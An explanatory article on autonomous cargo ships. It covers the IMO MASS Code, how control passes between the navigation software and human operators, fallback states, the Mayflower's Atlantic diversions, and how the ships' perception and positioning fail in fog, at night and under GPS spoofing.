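# Autonomous ships in unfamiliar conditions and the handover to human operators

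## What an autonomous ship does and where people remain in charge

An autonomous ship can operate, to a varying degree, without human interaction. This definition comes from the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted in May 2026. Companies in Norway, Japan and China now run a small number of cargo ships and ferries whose software can follow a route, detect other vessels and steer around them. The software does this within stated limits, such as a particular stretch of coast or a maximum wind speed. Beyond those limits the ship depends on a person, on board or ashore, who may have had little to do for hours and now has to understand the situation and act. The difficulty depends a good deal on which parts of the navigator's work the software had been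 doing and where the person is when they have to take over.

### The work of a bridge watch

On a conventional ship, an officer keeps the navigational watch from the bridge, commonly in four-hour turns. The officer spends most of the watch checking the ship's position against the planned route and looking out for other vessels, buoys, fishing gear and shallow water. The 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, known as the COLREGs, govern how ships must act when they meet. Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times by sight, hearing and any other available means.

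After seeing another ship, the officer has to judge whether the two will collide. The old test, which Rule 7 preserves, is to take compass bearings of the approaching ship. If the bearing hardly changes, there is a risk of collision, and an officer in doubt must assume that there is. Radar sets assess the same risk by calculation. If **r** is the other ship's position relative to one's own and **v** is its relative velocity, the time to the closest point of approach is *t* = −(**r**·**v**)/|**v**|², and the distance between the ships then is |**r** + *t***v**|. Two ships four nautical miles apart, heading straight for each other at 12 knots each, close at 24 knots and meet in ten minutes. The formula assumes that both ships keep their course and speed, and the officer has to judge whether they will.

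The ship then manoeuvres according to the type of encounter. Two powered ships meeting head-on both turn to starboard. When their courses cross, the one that has the other on its starboard side gives way, and an overtaking ship keeps clear of the ship it overtakes. The ship that does not have to give way (the "stand-on" vessel) keeps its course and speed at first. It may act once the other ship is plainly failing to give way, and must act when the other ship can no longer avoid the collision alone. Powered ships also give way to sailing vessels, vessels engaged in fishing and ships that cannot manoeuvre normally, which can be recognised by their lights and the shapes they hoist. In fog, when the ships cannot see each other, there is no stand-on vessel.

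The COLREGs call for action in "ample time" and with regard to good seamanship, and they allow a departure from the rules to avoid immediate danger, but they don't specify distances or times. Anyone who writes collision-avoidance software has to choose these figures.

### Sense, interpret, plan, steer

The MASS Code defines a "control action" as acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or carrying it out. An autonomous navigation system runs these same four steps in a loop.

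Sensing uses radar, cameras, satellite positioning and the automatic identification system (AIS), a radio broadcast in which ships give their identity, position, course and speed. In the interpreting step, the software identifies vessels and obstacles in the camera images and radar echoes, matches the echoes, images and AIS messages that belong to the same ship, and estimates where each ship is heading. Image recognition usually relies on machine learning, which means that engineers trained the software on examples instead of writing a description of what, say, a fishing boat looks like. The planner then searches for a course and speed that keep the ship in deep enough water, comply with the COLREGs and keep a safe distance from everything the earlier steps have detected. It cannot avoid objects that those steps missed. The last step sends commands to the rudder and engine, and the loop starts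 again with new measurements.

HiNAS Control, made by the South Korean company Avikus, is an autonomous navigation system that can be fitted to an ordinary ship. It uses artificial intelligence to detect vessels and obstacles, and it controls heading and engine speed through the ship's existing autopilot and bridge controls, according to a company statement relayed in PortNews' *Hong Kong shipowner Cido picks autonomous navigation for 20 China-built car carriers*.

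The loop does not cover all of a watchkeeper's work. Most autonomous navigation systems cannot yet evaluate sound signals or VHF radio calls, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026). The MASS Code requires compliance with the COLREGs, including their requirements on hearing, but its navigation chapter sets no specific standard for evaluating sound signals or radio calls. A foghorn, or a pilot boat's call to agree on which side to pass, may therefore not be understood unless a person is listening.

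The Code splits navigation into voyage planning, situational awareness (perceiving what is on and around the ship, understanding it and predicting what will happen next), collision and grounding avoidance, and following the route. An owner can automate any of these and leave the rest to people. Even if software draws up the voyage plan, the master must approve it before the ship uses it.

### The MASS Code and the labels in the press

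IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code at its session of 13–22 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July as a voluntary instrument. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) explains that this gives governments a chance to test the Code while IMO prepares a binding version. The Code applies to cargo ships under SOLAS, the main treaty on safety of life at sea, where the ship's flag state finds the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. It does not cover passenger ships, warships or high-speed cargo craft. The resolution that adopted it also invites governments to apply it to autonomous ships of less than 500 gross tonnage as far as practicable. The Code mostly sets goals and lets designers choose the equipment, but it requires a human master to be responsible for the ship at all times. The master may work ashore only if nobody is on board.

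Press reports often sort these ships into four "degrees of autonomy", which range from a crewed ship with automated aids to a fully autonomous one. The degrees come from an earlier IMO exercise on how existing treaties would apply to such ships. The adopted Code instead defines "modes of operation" by whether the ship's functions run autonomously or remotely, and whether people are on board. The mode can change during a voyage, so a single degree cannot describe the ship for the whole trip.

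The "Level 4" in Japanese announcements comes from another scale, the one carmakers use for self-driving cars. It means the ship can navigate without human intervention in a designated area under certain conditions. The level describes what the software can do, not how many people are aboard, so a Level 4 ship can have a full crew.

### Crew on board, supervising

In the most cautious arrangement, the crew keeps watch on the bridge and supervises the software. Many conventional ships already have something similar. The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill* reports that the shipping company Seaspan put a lookout aid from the firm Orca AI on 100 ships, alongside their normal crews. A ship becomes a MASS under the Code when autonomous or remotely operated technology augments or replaces functions that the crew on board would otherwise perform. Enhanced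 automation of the kind Seaspan uses does not by itself meet that definition.

Japan has the largest group of ships past that line. The Nippon Foundation launched the country's MEGURI2040 programme in 2020. Four of the programme's ships went through government inspection between December 2025 and March 2026, according to the foundation's *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026). They are a passenger ferry, two container ships and a roll-on/roll-off cargo ship whose route between Kushiro and Hitachi passes through fishing grounds and thick fog.

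The container ship Genbu is the only one of the four designed for autonomy from the start. It is about 134 metres long and can carry 700 standard containers, according to the Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Automated Coastal Container Vessel (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2026). It has sailed between Kobe and Tokyo, calling at ports on the way, since 30 January 2026. Inspectors checked that the sensors and the collision-avoidance planner worked properly. Besides navigating, the ship can berth itself, and it did so for the press at a Tokyo pier on 27 March, as *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation* reports.

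The ferry, Olympia Dream Seto, carries up to 500 passengers across a crowded stretch of the Seto Inland Sea, between Okayama and the island of Shodoshima. Because it is a passenger ship, it falls outside the scope of the MASS Code and sails under Japanese rules. The Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Automated Passenger Ferry (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2025) describes a two-stage inspection. After the first stage, a ship counts as an "initial MASS", and a person must still intervene in every task the automated system performs. The second stage removes that requirement, and the ferry passed it in December 2025. JST reported that the operator aimed to make full use of the autonomous functions once the crew had become more familiar with them. The crew can switch to manual control in case of danger, according to The Nation's *World's 1st autonomous passenger ship to start service in Japan*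 (2025).

The foundation's announcements give no crew numbers for any of the four ships. The foundation does refer throughout to lightening the crew's work, and the president of the All Japan Seamen's Union welcomed the project in the same terms. Most likely, Japanese crews are still aboard and do less of the steering, but the announcements don't show how much less.

A proposed variant would keep the crew aboard but take them off the bridge. In June 2026 the classification society ABS, which inspects and certifies ships, agreed with a shipowner, a shipyard and Avikus to study a "conditional unmanned bridge" for a very large ore carrier. The bridge would be unmanned only under defined low-risk conditions, such as an open-ocean passage, according to MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026).

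### Crew on board, with operators ashore

A remote operations centre is a place away from the ship where people can operate some or all of its functions. Under the Code, these remote operators should be at least as qualified as the international convention on seafarers' training requires. The Code also allows them to share a watch with the crew on board if everyone knows who has authority over what.

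Norway has gone furthest with autonomous cargo ships. Yara Birkeland is an electric container ship that carries fertiliser from a factory at Porsgrunn to the port of Brevik, 11 nautical miles and about an hour away. Its owner, Yara, reports that the ship made its first fully autonomous voyage, under human supervision, in March 2023. About a year later, three people were still aboard to supervise, for regulatory reasons, and Yara planned to cut this to two by moving the ship's electrician to the remote operations centre at Horten. Kongsberg, the technology group behind the ship's systems, said in 2024 that people were on the bridge at all times, as the law required, and that the ship had a crew of five at its launch. Staff at the Horten centre could take control of the ship remotely if necessary.

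The work that has since moved ashore is mostly engineering. From the centre, a chief engineer can monitor and control the power supply, ballast water and deck machinery of Yara Birkeland and the grocery company ASKO's two electric barges, Marit and Therese. Kongsberg Maritime said the plan covered all three ships when the classification society DNV approved it in principle. Regulators let the centre take on one ship in July 2025 and a second in October, and a trial with all three began in February 2026, according to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*. During the first shift of that trial, the technician in Horten worked with bridge teams aboard the ships.

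By early June 2026 all three were sailing without a chief engineer aboard. SINTEF, a research institute that takes part in the work, also reports in *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land* that Marit had two people on board while awaiting final approval to cross the Oslofjord with none. Yara Birkeland probably had two as well, given Yara's earlier plan, though the last crew number from the owner is about two years old. The navigator is due to move ashore next, followed by the captain. The MASS Code would require the same order, because the master would have to stay on board for as long as anyone else does.

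The Japanese ships also have shore support. The programme built two centres, one fixed and one that a vehicle can tow away from a natural disaster. On the day Genbu berthed in Tokyo, one centre supported both Genbu and the ferry.

The role of people aboard China's Zhi Fei is less clear. The ship is about 110 metres long, carries 300 standard containers and has run between Qingdao and Dongjiakou since April 2022, on trips of up to 89 nautical miles, according to Marine Insight. Its officers can steer it by hand, an operator can steer it from a shore station, or the software can navigate, including planning the route and avoiding collisions. On 21 February 2026 the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that Zhi Fei had completed the first "full-process unmanned operation" of a container vessel, docking by itself at an automated terminal in Qingdao, where suction pads secured the hull. "Unmanned"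 may mean that nobody was aboard or only that nobody touched the controls, and in either case it remains unclear who is on the bridge on a routine run.

### Nobody on board

Some ships work at sea with no crew aboard, mostly in surveying and surveillance. Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre Norwegian vessel that maps and inspects the seabed, is operated remotely. The survey company Ocean Infinity runs several uncrewed vessels at once from a shore centre for coastal surveillance in the Middle East. Haagensen (2026), in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People*, stresses that operators watch these vessels and intervene when required. He is an executive of Ocean Infinity, which sells this service, but his description fits SINTEF's account of Reach Remote 1.

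### Handover and takeover

Control can pass from software to a person in two ways. In a handover, the software starts the transfer when it detects a problem, such as fog cutting the cameras' range below a written limit, and prompts a person to take control. In a takeover, the person starts the transfer after noticing something wrong. For example, an officer might grab the controls after seeing an unlit boat that the software has missed. The software raises no alarm in that case because it has not detected a problem.

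The MASS Code defines neither word. Its nearest term is "override", which means taking control of a function away from autonomous or remote operation, regardless of who initiates it. The means of overriding the navigation system should be simple to operate, independent of that system and immediate in effect. The Code has separate provisions for transferring operation between the ship and a centre, or between two centres. Only one place may have control at a time, and it must be possible to see which place that is, both on the ship and ashore.

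SINTEF describes how a handover would work in the fleet centre it is developing with Kongsberg Maritime. In normal operation, the screens show only the most critical information about each ship, so that one crew can watch several. When a ship runs into difficulty, the system alerts the crew and the screens change to a full view of that ship. If two ships need help at once, another shore crew takes responsibility for one of them.

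Under the Code, crews and remote operators should be "always able and prepared" to take over from autonomous functions, with ample time and enough information to do so. The Code does not specify how many minutes they should have. An officer already on the bridge has had the chance to follow the traffic. A shore operator with three ships on a summary display knows less about each, and an officer asleep below while the bridge is empty knows nothing about the current situation when called.

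## How a ship's limits are defined and what it does on leaving them

Before an autonomous ship enters service, its designers must write down the conditions in which it can operate safely and what it will do if it leaves them. The flag state reviews both when it approves the ship. IMO's MASS Code sets out these limits for the whole ship and for each system on it.

The operational envelope describes the capabilities and limits of the whole ship. It covers the area of operation, the weather, the traffic, the reach of the communication networks, and how people and software divide the work in each phase of the voyage. The Code's template for the design document lists items such as wind speed, sea state, visibility, current and the number of ships within six nautical miles. The designer fills in the values, as the Code prescribes no figures.

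A system's operational design domain is the range of conditions in which it is designed to work. A camera system might need two nautical miles of visibility, for example. The domain also includes conditions inside the ship. A radar system designed to keep working with one of its two antennas broken does not leave its domain when one breaks. Each autonomous or remotely operated system should be able to detect whether it is within its domain, and the ship should raise an alert when a critical system has left its domain or is about to.

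### From normal operation to an unsafe state

A ship can remain within its envelope when one of its systems leaves its design domain. If the rest of the ship can compensate for that system, the ship is in a degraded state and may continue operating. The Code counts degraded states as part of normal operation when setting how many people the ship needs. Similarly, under its fire chapter, a fire confined to one compartment with no direct link to the control of the ship should not force the ship into a fallback state.

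A ship enters a fallback state when it can no longer stay within its envelope. The designers choose this state in advance, assess its risks and make sure they can test it. They also have to plan how the ship enters the state, stays there safely and recovers. A ship may have several fallback states for different failures, and its official record should show the order in which they apply.

If the ship goes beyond what its fallback state can handle, the operator activates a contingency plan. The Code leaves the content of these plans to the company, but it mentions shore-based assistance and emergencies involving several locations at once.

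Chapter 4 of the Code also defines an "unsafe state", in which a system is operating outside the envelope but has not reached a fallback state. The term includes a system that exceeds its capabilities in a way that could directly cause an accident if nobody corrects it. A ship might be in an unsafe state briefly, while it slows down, or for much longer if neither the software nor a person has noticed the problem. The Code calls for an alert when a ship outside its envelope cannot enter a fallback state, but the ship can raise this alert only after detecting that it has left the envelope.

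The Code uses "fallback state" inconsistently. Chapter 9 applies the term to systems that continue at reduced performance after a failure. Under chapter 8, this would be a degraded state if the ship were still within its envelope. Chapter 8's usage is more helpful in practice because it distinguishes a ship that may continue its voyage from one that may not.

### A voyage into fog

Suppose a 130-metre container ship is sailing along a coast at night with nobody aboard and a remote operator ashore. The figures below are assumptions for this example.

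| Condition | Limit with cameras working | Limit with cameras out |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | up to 14 m/s | up to 14 m/s |
| Visibility | at least 2 nautical miles | at least 0.5 nautical miles |
| Ships within six nautical miles | up to 10 | up to 4 |
| Speed | up to 12 knots | up to 8 knots |
| Interruption of the data link | up to 10 minutes | up to 30 seconds |

A ship's limits depend on which of its systems are working. The ship is within its envelope as long as it can handle the current conditions with those systems. A failure on board can put it outside the envelope even if the weather and traffic stay the same.

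At 02:00 the wind is 8 m/s, visibility is six miles and there are three other ships nearby. At 03:10 fog reduces visibility to one mile. The camera system is now outside its design domain, so the ship alerts the operator and slows from 12 knots to 8. Radar works in fog, and the navigation system still tracks the other three ships. The system could miss a small wooden boat, which may give a weak echo and carry no AIS, so the operator watches the radar picture as a second check. The ship is in a degraded state but still within its envelope.

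At 03:40 the data link drops. The ship could have continued for ten minutes if its cameras were working, but without them it has only 30 seconds, during which it travels about 120 metres, a little less than its own length. After that it is outside its envelope, even though the wind, visibility and traffic are still within the limits in the right-hand column.

The designers have decided that on this stretch of coast the ship should leave the shipping lane and hold its position in deep water nearby. Under the Code, the ship should be able to notify its remote operator when it enters a fallback state, but here the link that would carry the message is down. The operator can see that the connection is lost and must rely on the plan to know where the ship is heading. The operator can then at least warn the local traffic service by telephone.

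Now suppose a thruster fails and the current pushes the ship towards a shoal. The ship can no longer hold its position, so the contingency plan applies. It might drop anchor and broadcast a warning while the centre calls for a tug. The outcome could be worse if the software failed to register the lost link. The ship would then be in an unsafe state, continuing through the fog at 8 knots without its second check and raising no alarm.

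### Choosing a fallback

A car that cannot continue can usually stop and stay where it is, though stopping can be dangerous even on a road. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation in which a remotely driven car loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. Under the simulation's assumptions, this manoeuvre could be unsafe. A ship has the additional problem that it keeps moving after its engine stops.

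Slowing down is the mildest response, and the COLREGs already call for it when a ship needs more time to assess a situation. Two ships four miles apart and heading straight at each other at 12 knots each would meet in ten minutes, or in fifteen if one slowed to 4 knots. However, a rudder works less well at low speed, and a slow ship takes longer to get out of a busy crossing.

A stopped ship still drifts with the wind and current. If it stops two miles from a shoal, a 1.5-knot current can carry it there in 80 minutes. A 130-metre ship that swings sideways in a 200-metre-wide channel blocks most of the width.

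*Stranding Risk for Underactuated Vessels in Complex Ocean Currents* (2023) simulated 10,000 vessels drifting freely in a large area of the Pacific off California and Mexico. Within 10 days 1.67% had stranded, and within 90 days 5.04% had. The 90-day figure is probably too low, because the simulation stopped tracking vessels that left the area, and almost 19% had left by then. However, the study counted a vessel as stranded if it entered water less than 150 metres deep, and a cargo ship can float in much shallower water. The low percentages suggest that a vessel drifting in mid-ocean usually has days to wait for help, but they don't apply to a ship two miles off a coast.

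Holding position avoids the drift, but it takes power, a reliable position fix and enough thrust in every direction. Many cargo ships have one main propeller and a rudder, and cannot hold position in a strong wind from the side. A ship that holds position in a traffic lane is also an obstacle. The Code gives autonomous ships no privilege over conventional ones, so other crews have no special duty to keep clear of a ship whose software has entered a fallback state.

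Anchoring needs little power once the anchor is down, but it requires suitable depth, a seabed that will hold the anchor, and no cables or pipelines underneath. Under the COLREGs, ships must avoid anchoring in narrow channels if they can. Under the Code, it should be possible to activate the anchoring arrangements autonomously or remotely during a fallback state, so a ship with nobody aboard can also anchor.

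Continuing on a safe track makes sense when the ship has lost its link but its sensors and steering still work, especially in a channel where stopping would block other vessels. It is a poor choice when the sensors are the problem. Going to a refuge, such as a sheltered anchorage or the nearest port, gives people a chance to repair the ship, but it requires propulsion and enough energy for the trip. It also takes the ship into shallower water and heavier traffic, which are harder to navigate with a damaged system.

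No single fallback is safe everywhere, so designers have to choose one for each part of the route. The Code calls for more than one independent fallback state to be available at any time, depending on the risk assessment. Holding position and going to a refuge both fail if the ship loses its main power, so they are not independent of each other. An anchor that can be released without main power is independent of both, but it works only where the water is shallow enough.

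### When the data link fails

Losing the link between ship and shore is a special case because the operator on shore can no longer help. Chapter 17 of the Code deals with it mainly through prevention. The link should keep its full capacity after any single failure. If capacity falls, the most important data should get priority, following a ranking in the ship's design documents. Designers should set requirements for the link in each phase of the voyage and monitor it against them, with measures ready for a weak or lost connection. These include entering a fallback state "when necessary", so a short interruption in open water may need no action.

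The Code is stricter about security. If someone has compromised the remote operations centre, a separate mechanism should cut off the centre's communications and control. Unless another control location takes over, the ship should then enter a fallback state until it can connect to a secure centre. The ship has to cope with this deliberate loss of the link as it would with an accidental one. Its machinery and electrical systems should also tolerate a lost or weak connection.

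*A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a small uncrewed vessel that communicates by satellite. If the link is interrupted, the vessel can stop operating and drift with the tide and wind, or continue without an operator and risk a collision or grounding. Software that interprets camera images takes over during the interruption, but this helps only if the software can handle the conditions at the time.

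*Model Checking for Decision Making System of Long Endurance Unmanned Surface Vehicle* (2021) gives an example of explicit rules for a lost communication link. If a vessel following its route loses communication, it switches to holding position only if it has enough battery charge, detects no fault and does not have to give way to another vessel. It returns to its route when communication is restored, the battery has enough charge and the shore station has sent new waypoints. The researchers wrote such rules in a formal logic so that a computer could check them against every state in a model of the system. This check can reveal combinations of events that the rules don't cover, as long as the model includes those events.

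Like the fog example, the case Brettin and colleagues analyse for road vehicles combines a lost link with another problem. A remote operator is guiding a car through roadworks because the automation cannot handle them, and then the connection fails. The automation is already outside its design domain, so the car may have no defined way to respond. Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote driving only where the vehicle can reach a low-risk condition without the operator, using a dedicated system if necessary.

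The same rule would make sense at sea. In the fog example, it would allow the voyage to continue because the ship could reach deep water on radar alone. It would rule out a narrow river where the ship could neither hold position nor anchor without blocking traffic. The rule comes from a proposal in a preprint about cars and is not in the MASS Code, but designers could write it into an operational envelope. Common technical standards for the communications link are also unfinished. The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) reports in *MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships) (Revision 4)* that it is developing a recommendation on communications for autonomous ships.

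### The Mayflower's diversions

The Mayflower Autonomous Ship shows how fallbacks worked on an ocean voyage before the Code existed. The non-profit ProMare ran the crewless research vessel, which was 50 feet long and weighed five tons, with IBM as its main technology partner. Most of what is known about the ship's failures comes from ProMare and IBM.

The ship left Plymouth, England, for its first Atlantic crossing on 15 June 2021 and covered 450 nautical miles in three days. On the evening of 17 June it lost power and speed. IBM's *The Mayflower Autonomous Ship Project* (2021) explains that a flexible metal coupling between the generator and its exhaust had broken. The ship then depended on its solar panels, which produced too little electricity in bad weather. ProMare's team assessed the fault from shore and ordered the ship to turn back.

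The ship sailed for another 30 hours before its speed fell to about 3 knots. Even at its earlier average of 7 knots, it would have covered less than half the distance home in that time. It then went into a loiter mode to save power for its communication and video systems. A support boat reached it on 19 June and attached a line. Loitering was a sensible fallback there because the team needed the ship's position more than speed, but close to a coast it could have put the ship aground.

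The second attempt began in late April 2022. In early May the team diverted the ship to Horta in the Azores, where engineers found that an isolation switch related to the generator had failed. ProMare said the switch was not essential for autonomous operation, according to The Maritime Executive's *Updated* (2022). CBS News reported that a team member still had to fly out to make repairs.

The ship left Horta on 20 May. About a week later the charging circuit for the generator's starter batteries developed a fault, and on 30 May the team switched to the backup navigation computer, according to The Maritime Executive's *Mayflower Autonomous Ship Diverts After Second Mechanical Failure* (2022). Under the Code, a ship running on its backup computer would probably be in a degraded state. ProMare chose not to continue to the United States in this condition and diverted to Halifax, which Seapower's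 *Mayflower Autonomous Ship Reaches Canada After Mechanical Issues* describes as the closest viable port. Another vessel towed the Mayflower for the last 186 miles of the roughly 3,490-mile voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *Mayflower Autonomous Ship Completes Atlantic Crossing in Canada* (2022).

IBM and ProMare said the Mayflower's navigation software worked well throughout, but no independent investigation seems to have checked this. The faults they describe were all mechanical or electrical. The ship's diversions are therefore good evidence that a ship without a crew can be stranded by the failure of a part that an engineer aboard might have fixed. They provide little evidence of how well a ship would choose a fallback by itself, because on both voyages people ashore diagnosed the problem and chose the response over a working satellite link.

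### Conditions that no written limit describes

In the fog example, some measurements crossed a limit. Suppose instead that the same container ship sails the same coast on a clear afternoon, with light wind, ten miles of visibility, two other ships nearby and a good data link. A small motorboat lies still ahead, flying the flag that means divers are in the water. The camera system detects a boat, and the planner steers the ship past it at the distance it would keep from any other anchored boat. Every value in the table is within its limits, so the ship raises no alert, even though there may be a diver in its path.

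*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) gives this flag and a vessel on fire as examples of hazards where the right action depends on what the scene means. Conventional collision-avoidance software works with the positions and movements of objects, and image-recognition systems for ships recognise only a limited set of categories. A scene is out-of-distribution for such a system if it is unlike the system's training data. Christensen and colleagues point out that the conditions in which a learned system works well are implicit in that data, so they are hard to list.

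The table for the example voyage has five rows, whereas a single colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels contains more than six million numbers. Many different scenes fit the description "visibility at least two miles", so a ship can be within its limits while its camera images are out-of-distribution, or unlike those used in training. A ship can also leave its limits while the images remain familiar. If the wind rises to 15 m/s, for example, the container ship has left its envelope, perhaps because its thrusters can't hold it in place, but the camera images look much the same as in training.

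Designers could try to close the gap by adding another limit, such as requiring every object in view to belong to a category the system has learned. But the ship would have to check this with the same software that might mistake an unfamiliar object for a familiar one. A separate monitor that checks for unusual images could help. Keeping the ship on one short route could also help because most of the scenery repeats, though a burning boat or a group of divers can appear on any route.

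Under the Code, software should have an "explicit and well-defined" design domain, and systems should detect whether they are within it. A camera system could misread the divers' flag even when every condition written in its domain is met. The ship might then be in an unsafe state under the second part of the definition, because the system has exceeded its capabilities without crossing any written limit.

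Even if a monitor recognises that something is wrong, the planned fallback may not suit the scene. For example, a ship should not hold position next to a burning vessel. Christensen and colleagues built a prototype in which an AI model that interprets images chooses between holding position and a few short manoeuvres that stay in safe water. They tested it on 40 harbour scenes, and in those with a fire its choices increased the distance from the danger. The prototype used only cameras and was field-tested in a single harbour run, so the results show that the idea can work but not how reliable it would be on a cargo ship.

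If no monitor detects the problem, someone on board or ashore has to notice the flag and take over before the ship reaches the divers.

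## How autonomous navigation fails in unfamiliar conditions

In the example of the divers' flag, the image-recognition software makes the error, and the planner and rudder work correctly but act on it. Errors often pass through the navigation loop like this because each step treats the previous step's result as correct. A missed boat, a false position or a wrong prediction of another ship's next move can all lead to the same collision.

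### Objects that the software misses or invents

Obstacles are hard to detect largely because they appear small in the camera image. In an image 1,920 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees of the horizon, a five-metre boat one nautical mile away is about five pixels long. A ship doing 12 knots would reach it in five minutes. Neural networks usually condense an image as they process it, so one cell in a later layer represents a block of pixels. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026), a review of the field, explains that this can erase small objects. The earlier layers keep the detail, but they also respond to ripples, reflections and rain.

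An experiment in *LaRS* (Žust, Perš and Kristan, 2023) shows how much a network depends on familiar scenes. LaRS is a collection of about 4,000 images taken from boats on lakes, rivers and seas, in which people have labelled every pixel. The researchers trained the same network on different image collections and tested it each time on the same LaRS images. An obstacle counted as detected if the network marked at least 70% of its area. Recall is the share of real obstacles that the network detected, and precision is the share of its detections that were real. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

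| Training images | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaRS | 67.6 | 80.4 | 73.4 |
| Two older collections combined | 55.0 | 67.5 | 60.6 |
| One older collection, sea scenes only | 28.2 | 69.9 | 40.2 |

The network trained only on sea scenes still found 70% of the obstacles, but it reported about five false obstacles for every two real ones. With LaRS training, the ratio was about one false to two real. Unfamiliar water therefore caused more false detections than missed obstacles. False detections are also hazardous because, as Žust and colleagues point out, a vessel might keep stopping to avoid obstacles that aren't there. The older collections' smaller size could explain part of the drop in performance, but probably not most of it, because the two combined held about 2,000 images, compared with 2,600 in the LaRS training set.

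*4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results from the workshop's competition, which now uses LaRS. In one contest, software must outline everything in the scene and name its category, and is scored from 0 to 100. The best system, which the organisers ran outside the competition, scored 95.4 on water, sky and fixed structures such as piers, and 43.0 on the eight categories of floating or moving objects, which include boats, buoys, swimmers and animals. The best system in the 2023 paper scored 94.7 and 21.8. Software has become much better at recognising objects on the water in three years, but it still recognises them far less well than water, sky and fixed structures.

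Part of the low score comes from objects that the network detected but put in the wrong category. In 2023, the best system's recognition score for these objects rose from below 30 to 44.6 when the scoring ignored category. The network often labelled objects from rare categories as the more common "boat/ship". This is a smaller error than missing the object, but a planner may steer much too close to a swimmer labelled as a boat. The network also often missed small buoys, swimmers and animals altogether, labelling them as water.

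A ship also has to do this work quickly. Another of the 2026 contests required entries to process at least 30 images a second on a small onboard computer. The winner found 69.7% of the obstacles and reached an F1 score of 66.0, slightly below the 2025 winner's 67.1. In a contest with thermal cameras, which image heat, nearly two-thirds of the labelled objects were smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. The winning entry combined six networks and took two to three minutes per image on a data-centre processor. A ship at 12 knots covers between 740 and 1,100 metres in that time. The third-placed entry came close to the same accuracy at 1.5 images a second.

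### From day to night

The sharpest comparison between familiar and unfamiliar scenes in the 2026 competition uses images from *MULTIAQUA* (Muhovič and Perš, 2025). Muhovič and Perš collected them on a river, a lake and the coast of Slovenia, using a boat that carried colour and thermal cameras, a laser scanner and other sensors. They recorded five sessions by day and one at night, on the Ljubljanica river, so that engineers could train models on the daytime images and test them on the night ones.

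The score in the table below measures how well the software marked moving or floating obstacles. It is the area the software's outline shares with the true outline, divided by the total area the two cover, times 100.

| System | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' reference system | 70.1 | 37.0 |
| First place | 78.8 | 35.4 |
| Second place | 70.3 | 7.4 |
| Third place | 60.7 | 13.5 |

The reference system and the second-placed entry scored almost the same by day, but at night one lost about half of its score and the other lost nine-tenths. Nobody could have known from the daytime results which would fail. The thermal camera and laser scanner still provided information in the dark, but a network trained in daylight can learn to rely on the colour image and make little use of the other sensors. Kiefer and colleagues credit the winner's result partly to training that deliberately included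 poor visibility.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the effect. The teams could adjust their software using the correct answers for the daytime images, but they didn't have the answers for the night images. The score also falls when the software finds an obstacle but outlines it roughly. All the night images come from one recording on a river, which is very different from a shipping lane.

### Fog, rain, glare and waves

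Bad weather affects some systems more than others. Žust and colleagues found that the networks they tested did worst in rain, with a dirty lens, and among plants or debris. Scores also fell substantially at night and in strong reflections, but the networks did comparatively well in fog and sun glitter.

The fog result is probably due in part to how the images were labelled. Annotators worked only from the images and marked any area they could not make out as an area to ignore. A boat completely hidden by fog would have no label, so the network could not lose points for missing it. LaRS therefore measures how well software recognises what a person could recognise in the same image, but not how many boats were really there, which is what matters to a ship in fog.

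*Bridging the Gap Between Image Restoration and Navigational Safety in Hazy Conditions* (2026) gives a reason why the software on ships may be especially vulnerable to haze. Detectors that locate and classify objects in a single pass are fast enough for a ship's computer. Detectors that first pick out promising regions and then examine each one again are slower and better suited to shore stations, but the second look may help them keep more of their accuracy in severe haze.

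Unlike fog, glare raises the contrast of an image so much that objects can disappear into its very bright or very dark parts, as Muhovič and Perš describe. Training on more images of glare helps only where the camera has recorded some trace of the object.

Radar does not depend on light, but waves and rain also return echoes, called clutter. To filter out clutter, radars commonly report a target only if its echo is a set number of times stronger than the average echo around it. If a rough sea triples that average, a boat's echo must be three times as strong to appear on the screen. A steel ship's echo is still easily strong enough, but a small wooden or plastic boat may disappear from the screen. The radar has not malfunctioned, and its picture may look cleaner than before.

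Benchmark scores don't directly give the rate at which a ship would miss boats at sea. LaRS includes scenes chosen because an earlier network had failed on them, and many of its images were taken from small boats on rivers and lakes. A cargo ship carries its cameras much higher, also has radar, and has many chances to detect the same object as it approaches. These repeated chances help much less than they would if misses were independent, because a boat that disappears in the sun's reflection in one frame usually does so in the next. With independent misses and a 30% chance of one in each image, ten in a row would happen only about six times in a million.

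### False positions and false identities

An autonomous ship also needs to know its position, which it gets mainly from satellite signals that are very weak by the time they arrive. A stronger transmitter on the same frequency can drown them out (jamming) or replace them with a convincing imitation (spoofing). Jamming is easier to handle because the receiver loses its fix and the ship can treat this as a sensor failure, whereas a spoofed receiver keeps reporting a plausible but false position.

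Suppose a ship is following the middle of a channel 200 metres wide, and a spoofer shifts its reported position to the left by half a metre per second. The navigation system treats this as a one-knot current from the right and steers right to compensate, as it should in a real current. The ship therefore moves right at half a metre per second and reaches the edge of the channel after 200 seconds, while the display still shows it exactly on its route.

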